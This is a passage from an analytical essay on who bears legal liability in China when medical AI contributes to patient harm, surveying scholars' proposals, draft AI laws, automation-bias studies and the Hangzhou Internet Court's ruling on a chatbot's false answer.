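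*人机协作的法律形态及过失认定*, a 2025 article in a Beihang University journal, proposes an even larger departure. It distinguishes care in which AI assists from care in which AI leads. In assisted care, physicians must still do all the work they would have done without the software. AI could lead only if it were significantly and comprehensively better than human doctors and suited to clinical use. Physicians should then normally carry out its decision, and could reject or change it only after a careful procedure and with sufficient reason. If they saw an obvious error or another serious risk, they would consult other experts before making the final decision. A physician who overruled the software too readily could then be negligent, which reverses the assistance rule.

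### Adapting the rules on fault

Most scholars who have written on the subject prefer to keep the Civil Code's two claims, for careless treatment and for defective products, and to specify what each requires when AI is involved. Li Runsheng and Shi Biao predicted in *Application and Adjustment of Medical Damage Liability Rules* (2019) that "AI decision-making + doctor reviewing" would become regular practice and strain the conventional rules.

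A central article in this debate is *诊疗人工智能的医疗损害责任* (2023), which Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law published in the law journal 中国法学. According to Liu and Hou, Zheng argues that diagnostic AI does not change the doctor-patient relationship, so the software remains an aid and the hospital remains liable for treatment. Zheng says courts should judge physicians by a "reasonable physician" standard and protect their discretion when they work with a machine. Zheng also holds that the producer is liable without fault for a defective product.

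Wang and Zhou suggest that, under such discretion, a physician who disagrees with the software is not negligent if a considerable number of respected colleagues would support the chosen treatment, even if it later proves wrong. But discretion does not protect a physician who simply ignores the software. One who insists on a traditional treatment for the sake of absolute safety, and disregards a newer one the software suggested, may also be at fault.

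In *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, Zhang Xiaomei (张晓梅, 2026) argues that the software's output is not in itself the "medical standard of the time" by which courts measure fault, so following or departing from it does not alone determine whether a physician was negligent. Zhang's test considers how the physician reached the decision rather than the decision itself. It imposes a "duty of prudent reassessment", which requires the physician to use the software with care and actually check its result.

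Some scholars think that ordinary fault liability will fail as software becomes more autonomous. 刘瑞爽 (Liu Ruishuang), who thinks the present rules work for limited assistance, argues this in the same 2025 article. If an autonomous system causes harm that nobody could foresee or control, making the hospital pay amounts to liability without fault, for which Liu finds no legal basis. Requiring the patient to prove fault is also a poor solution, because the patient cannot see inside the algorithm and no statute says what a hospital must do to use AI properly. Product liability fits badly too, because an autonomous system's risks, unlike a conventional product's, can change after it goes on sale.

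Liu Ruishuang proposes a rule of presumed fault. New legislation would impose duties on the "operators" of medical AI, a term that covers designers, providers and users, and would set a "rational AI" standard. An operator would be liable unless it proved that it had fulfilled its duties and met the standard. An AI would meet the standard if it outperformed other human techniques of the time, offered a better balance of costs and benefits, and posed no evident risk of escaping control. This would reverse the usual burden of proof for hospitals, but they would also know what records to keep to defend themselves.

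Liu and Hou would keep fault as the basis for claims against hospitals but ease the patient's burden of proof at particular points. Once a patient had shown that the AI gave a wrong suggestion and that a doctor acted on it, the producer or hospital would have to prove that there was no defect or no causal link. To make this workable, they want AI systems to carry tamper-proof recorders and courts to be able to order limited disclosure of source code when strictly necessary. They would excuse medical staff who followed every standard procedure and could not have foreseen the error. 刘谢慈 and 张璧瑜 also want a lighter burden of proof for patients, while keeping AI's status as a product and an aid.

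### Insurance, compensation funds and the draft AI laws

A patient can still go uncompensated under these rules if nobody was at fault and the product met its standard, or if the company responsible has no money. Liu and Hou propose two safeguards. The first is compulsory liability insurance, modelled on China's traffic insurance, for the producers and sellers of medical AI and the hospitals that use it. The second is a compensation fund, which industry and government would set up jointly and finance from levies, public money and donations. It would pay when insurance did not cover the harm or nobody could identify a liable party.

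They also suggest that in rare cases a court could order the developer or hospital to contribute on grounds of fairness, under Article 1186 of the Civil Code. That is a weak basis, because the article lets a court divide a loss between blameless parties only where another law provides for it. A statutory fund would be more secure.

Liu Ruishuang reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Harm from a system that has completely escaped human control resembles an act of God and might excuse the operator, but it seems unjust to leave the patient with the whole loss. Liu suggests exploring New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme and the United States' programme for children injured by vaccines as models.

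A general AI law could contain such rules, and two groups of scholars have each drafted one. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the first, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues wrote the second, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which sets out situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI tools. This list is wider than the Civil Code's list for medical products, which does not include developers. AGORA's entry on the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates the proposal to 16 March 2024 and records that it has not become law. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed what such a law should contain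 in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a forum that included members of both groups. The journal's editors noted considerable disagreement over the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024) proposes a more precise scheme for the future law, with liability without fault for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI. The risk level would therefore determine what a victim must prove. Chen and Wang also sort AI by risk, but to decide when a physician must sign. Under the 2024 scheme, the first party liable would be the provider or the user, depending on whether the AI was a product or a service, and not the developer.

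### Legal personality for AI

A minority would hold the AI itself liable. The American lawyer John Frank Weaver makes the fullest argument for this in *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019), which Zheng Zhifeng translated into Chinese. Weaver distinguishes AI that mainly offers convenience from AI that improves human performance at work, and says people have a duty to supervise only the second kind. If the supervisor was not at fault, nobody else who dealt with the AI caused the harm, and the product had no defect, Weaver would give the AI legal personality and pay the victim from insurance or a reserve fund held for the AI. Weaver argues that this would reflect the true cause of the accident, compensate victims promptly and encourage manufacturers to innovate.

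A few Chinese scholars are open to giving AI legal personality. Liu and Hou report that Liu Huiming and Zhang Shengnan would consider it for a future "strong" AI with a high degree of autonomy, though not for today's medical robots. Liu Ruishuang thinks a limited form deserves consideration, in which AI could, for example, own assets and be sued, but would have none of the personal rights of human beings.

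Most of the scholars whom Liu and Hou survey, including Zheng, reject legal personality for AI. Wang Yihan and Wang Zhu argue that AI has no consciousness and that its autonomy is purely technical, so it remains a medical device. Others object that people design the algorithms and should answer for them. Liu Ruishuang sets out the moral objection that personality for machines would damage human dignity and make it harder in practice to assign responsibility. An AI also has no money unless a person or company provides it, so any liability it bore would still depend on somebody else's insurance. Liu and Hou think it more pragmatic to keep treating AI as a tool and to require the companies and hospitals behind it to carry insurance.

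### The positions compared

| Position | Who pays | Basis | What the physician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital first (experts in People's Daily) | Hospital | Fault of the institution or its staff | Make the decision and supervise the software |
| Developer for technical failure (Deng) | Provider or producer, directly or through the hospital's recourse | Defective product | Use independent judgement and avoid over-reliance |
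| Unsigned use of low-risk software (Chen and Wang) | Registrant | New rules tied to the registration certificate | Nothing for that result |
| Signed use of higher-risk software (Chen and Wang) | Hospital for careless review | Fault, as now | Review and sign |
| Adapted fault rules (Zheng, Zhang Xiaomei, Wang and Zhou) | Hospital for careless treatment; producer for a defect | Fault; product liability | Act as a reasonable physician and reassess the output |
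| Presumed fault for autonomous AI (Liu Ruishuang) | Operator that cannot prove compliance | New legislation | Follow the rules set for using AI |
| Insurance and fund (Liu and Hou) | Insurer, or the fund if there is no cover or no liable party | New legislation | Stay vigilant and correct obvious errors |
| Legal personality (Weaver) | Insurance or reserve fund held for the AI | New legislation | Supervise AI that supports the physician's work |

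## The questions on which the positions divide

The scholars' proposals depend partly on how physicians behave when they use software and on what a court can find out afterwards. Researchers have tested some of this, mostly outside China.

### Can a physician really check the output?

Making the hospital pay for careless review makes sense if a careful physician would usually notice the software's error. If most careful physicians would miss it, their signature mainly moves the cost of the error from the developer to the hospital, and the case for making the registrant or an insurer pay is stronger. The relevant research is on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

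*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered suggestions. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. China's repealed 2017 norm also required 20 hours of theory, and the trial suggests that such training does not protect physicians enough against AI errors. But no hospital would keep a product that was wrong half the time, so the trial provides little evidence of how often physicians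 would be misled in practice.

A mammography experiment is closer to the example of the missed lung nodule. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less. False alarms did not have the same effect, and readers cleared more of the wrongly flagged normal cases with the software than without it.

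Experience helps doctors resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers most and did not change how often very experienced readers rated scans "unremarkable".

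Chinese hospitals already rely on this kind of review on a large scale. Beijing Tiantan Hospital's system drafts head CT reports in under a minute for a doctor to check, and more than 40 institutions now use this workflow. The system's diagnostic accuracy is nearly 80 percent, according to *哪些“AI医生”已上岗?* (2026) in People's Daily's overseas edition. At that rate, roughly one draft in five contains a wrong diagnosis for the doctor to catch. The same article reports that more than 1,000 institutions, some in Tibet and Xinjiang, use a heart ultrasound system from Beijing Anzhen Hospital. In Shanghai's Pudong district, 46 community health centres have Med-Go, a language model that doctors at East Hospital developed, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

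The plan to bring AI to nearly all primary care by 2030 would extend this review to doctors who often have no specialist nearby. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. There is also little sign that AI has freed up time for Chinese radiologists. *Radiologist burnout* cites a national survey of 6,726 of them in which burnout was slightly more common among AI users (40.9 percent) than among non-users (38.6 percent), although the survey cannot show that AI was the cause.

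Defenders of the assistance rule can reply that physicians with AI still make fewer mistakes overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA, an assistant that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

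*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports similar evidence from Spain, where 13 family doctors were tested in 260 simulated consultations. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three guesses in 74.6 percent of cases with AI and 62.3 percent without. The doctors also agreed with the software's wrong suggestions more often when they could see them, but that difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker.

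The best evidence from real patients comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025), which compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The software appeared only when it detected a possible mistake, which is quite different from giving the doctor a finished draft to approve.

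However, the benefit is not guaranteed. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 assessments with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion 38 times and corrected their own mistakes 29 times.

So AI can reduce total errors while physicians remain poor at catching the ones it makes. This complicates the fault standard in Article 1221. A hospital could use the mammography results to argue that most competent readers would also have missed the cancer once the software had missed it. A court need not accept this, because the standard concerns what physicians should do, and most of them may be careless. But if the court demands a level of vigilance that few careful physicians reach, it comes close to imposing liability without fault. Liu Ruishuang expected that difficulty with autonomous systems, and the experiments suggest it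 may already arise with software that only assists.

### Is the software a product?

The answer decides whether the patient has to prove carelessness, which a claim over a service generally requires and a product claim does not.

The answer is fairly clear for registered imaging software, because Article 1223 covers medical devices. Chen and Wang count 77 class III products with deep-learning algorithms that the drug regulator approved between January 2019 and June 2024. The regulator defines AI medical software by the data it uses, and includes programs that analyse data from medical devices, such as scans. Programs that suggest a diagnosis from the text of a patient's record rely on medical knowledge, and device regulation does not cover whether that knowledge is correct. Text-based decision support and generative AI therefore fell outside device regulation in 2024. The 2025 opinions call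 for grading AI products by risk, which may eventually change what counts as a medical device but does not by itself make any program one.

The nearest court ruling on unregistered software concerns a university application. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the error and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the chatbot's provider for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), and neither side appealed.

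宋朵云 and 吴永安 (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, give the court's reasoning in detail. The chatbot's promise bound nobody, because AI is not a legal person and the company had not used the chatbot to make an offer. The court also held that generative AI is a service and not a product, so the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 applied. It gave four reasons:

- The service has no specific purpose and no workable standard for quality inspection.
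- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates.
- Liability without fault could overburden providers and hold back the AI industry.

The provider still had duties of care. It had to screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, and use standard industry techniques to improve accuracy. Where major interests were at stake, the warning had to be direct and immediate. The court found that the provider had met these duties.

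The ruling does not bind other courts, and its reasons fit some medical software much better than others. The first reason does not apply to registered imaging software, which has a stated purpose and whose performance the regulator has reviewed. The second is weak for any program that suggests a drug dose. The user in Hangzhou had also claimed a purely economic loss, and the court said that such a loss does not in itself make the provider's conduct unlawful. It contrasted this with harm to personality or property rights. The law protects life and health more strongly than economic interests, so an injured patient would start from a stronger position even if the court treated the software as a service.

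The ruling best fits cases in which a patient consults a general chatbot at home. Such advice can affect hospital care. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China, in which researchers offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Although only 17 percent of those offered the chatbot used it, the share of patients who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23 percent.

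Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse short-term outcomes. But if a patient refuses a necessary drug because of a chatbot's warning, the hospital could argue under Article 1224 that the patient refused proper treatment, and the chatbot's provider could rely on the Hangzhou ruling. The patient might then receive no compensation.

Language models that hospitals install for clinical work fall between these cases. They began as general models, but a hospital that adapts one to suggest diagnoses has given it a specific purpose. Some hospitals also develop their own models. If Med-Go is a product, East Hospital might be its producer and could be liable without fault to patients at community centres whom its doctors have never seen.

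Xiao Wan (肖芄), a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, defends the fault rule in comments published with 宋朵云 and 吴永安's article. Xiao argues that conventional products have fixed functions and limits, while generative AI produces a unique response each time, and that strict liability this early could discourage innovation. This is a reasonable defence of the rule for general chatbots, but the rule would have an odd result for clinical software. A developer whose imaging software went through registration would be liable for defects without fault, while one whose text-based tool needed no registration would be liable only if careless, even if a doctor used both products to diagnose the same patient.

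### Can a patient prove a defect or a cause?

A model that nobody can explain mainly hurts the patient's case in a claim for careless treatment or a careless service, but it mainly hurts the defendant's case in a medical product claim, where the defendant must prove that there was no defect. Wang and Zhou's search found no medical AI case, so how a Chinese court would handle the evidence is still a guess.

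For registered imaging software, opacity may matter less than many scholars fear. An expert who does not know why the program missed a nodule can still run the same version on the patient's scan and on a large set of scans with known diagnoses, then compare the results with the registration documents. This is possible only if the supplier has kept the version the hospital used. Chen and Wang point out that some software keeps learning in use, so the original assessment may no longer describe it. A forensic physician can judge whether a nodule was visible, but would probably need a software specialist to test whether an update had made the program worse.

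Generative models are harder to test because, as Xiao says, nobody can fully reproduce an output. An expert who asks the same question again may get a different answer, so the record of the original exchange becomes the main evidence. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG advises AI providers to keep incident logs and past versions of their warnings in case of litigation. Her advice is meant to help providers defend themselves, but the records could also help a patient who managed to obtain them.

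A log of the software's output is not enough to prove causation. The plaintiff in Hangzhou also failed to prove it, because the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. In medicine, a physician decides whether to act on the output, so the producer can argue that the physician would have made the same mistake alone. Chanda and colleagues could separate the software's influence from the physicians' own errors because the physicians recorded an answer before seeing the software's. A hospital system that stored the doctor's first reading would give experts the same evidence, but there is no independent reading if the software writes the first draft.

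The error may also have started in the patient's record. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* describes high rates of error in Chinese electronic records, including in diagnoses and surgical details. A model that correctly processes a false record will still produce bad advice, and the hospital is then more likely to be at fault than the developer.

Proving that a program errs too often requires data from many patients. Hospitals and developers hold this data, but they may not have collected it systematically. Shenzhen's health commission wrote that as of April 2025 the city had no effective way to monitor medical AI risks and warn of them, and that its hospitals evaluated the technology inconsistently. Shenzhen is one of China's main technology centres, so smaller cities are unlikely to be much further ahead.

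These difficulties support Liu and Hou's proposal to shift the burden of proof once a patient has shown that a doctor acted on a wrong AI suggestion. The main objection is that this could make producers pay for mistakes that physicians would have made anyway. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA and the physician's final answer were both wrong in 61 decisions, and that in 44 of those the physician was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. These were test questions, so the proportion may be quite different in a hospital. But it suggests that a presumption of causation should be easy to rebut where there is a record of the physician's answer before seeing the AI's. A stronger presumption would be fairer where the hospital or supplier designed a system that kept no such record.

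In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu Xiaofeng (朱晓峰, 2026) takes a similarly selective approach to false personal information generated by AI. Zhu also finds causation hard to prove, but would presume fault only when the defendant is a processor of personal information and would otherwise keep the ordinary fault rule.

### Could ignoring a correct AI warning become negligence?

The assistance rule leaves a physician free to reject AI output, but the standard of care in Article 1221 can rise without a change to that rule. Once studies show that a widely used program prevents errors, specialist guidelines may begin to recommend that physicians respond to its alerts, or forensic experts may begin to expect it. A court would eventually ask a physician who ignored an alert to explain why.

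If the government meets its 2030 target, a small clinic will find it harder to argue that AI support is beyond the local standard of medicine. An expert might cite evidence such as the Kenyan results. Attitudes in the profession are already changing, and several frontline clinicians told 董 that AI will eliminate only the doctors who cannot use it.

There is also good evidence that physicians ignore useful advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials, including one from 2026, in which physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

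In 219 decisions in the CORA experiment, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them. After seeing its answer, the physicians ended up right in 141, so in these cases they would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer. This supports the proposal in the Beihang University journal that physicians should need a sufficient reason to overrule software that is clearly better than they are.

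However, a test question contains all the information the physician will get, while a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and may know things the software does not. Agarwal and colleagues found that such contextual information improved radiologists' performance. A duty to follow the software would also discourage physicians from overruling it when it is wrong, because following it would be a safe defence and overruling it a legal risk. The experiments on automation bias suggest that physicians already overrule incorrect software too rarely.

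Developers' fear of liability could make this worse. Chen and colleagues attribute their chatbot's preference for tests over medicines to this fear, since patients and the health system, not the developer, bear the cost of an unnecessary test. If physicians had to act on every warning, developers would have a reason to issue more, and patients would undergo more tests. More alerts also take more time. In the mammography experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

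A court can avoid most of these problems by requiring physicians to consider a warning without requiring them to obey it. This is close to Zhang Xiaomei's duty of prudent reassessment. A physician should owe more explanation for rejecting an alert from a registered product with a known error rate, used for its approved purpose, than for rejecting a remark from a general chatbot. A radiologist who never looks at such an alert is probably negligent already, but one who considers it and has a sound reason to disagree should not be considered negligent, even if the software proves right.
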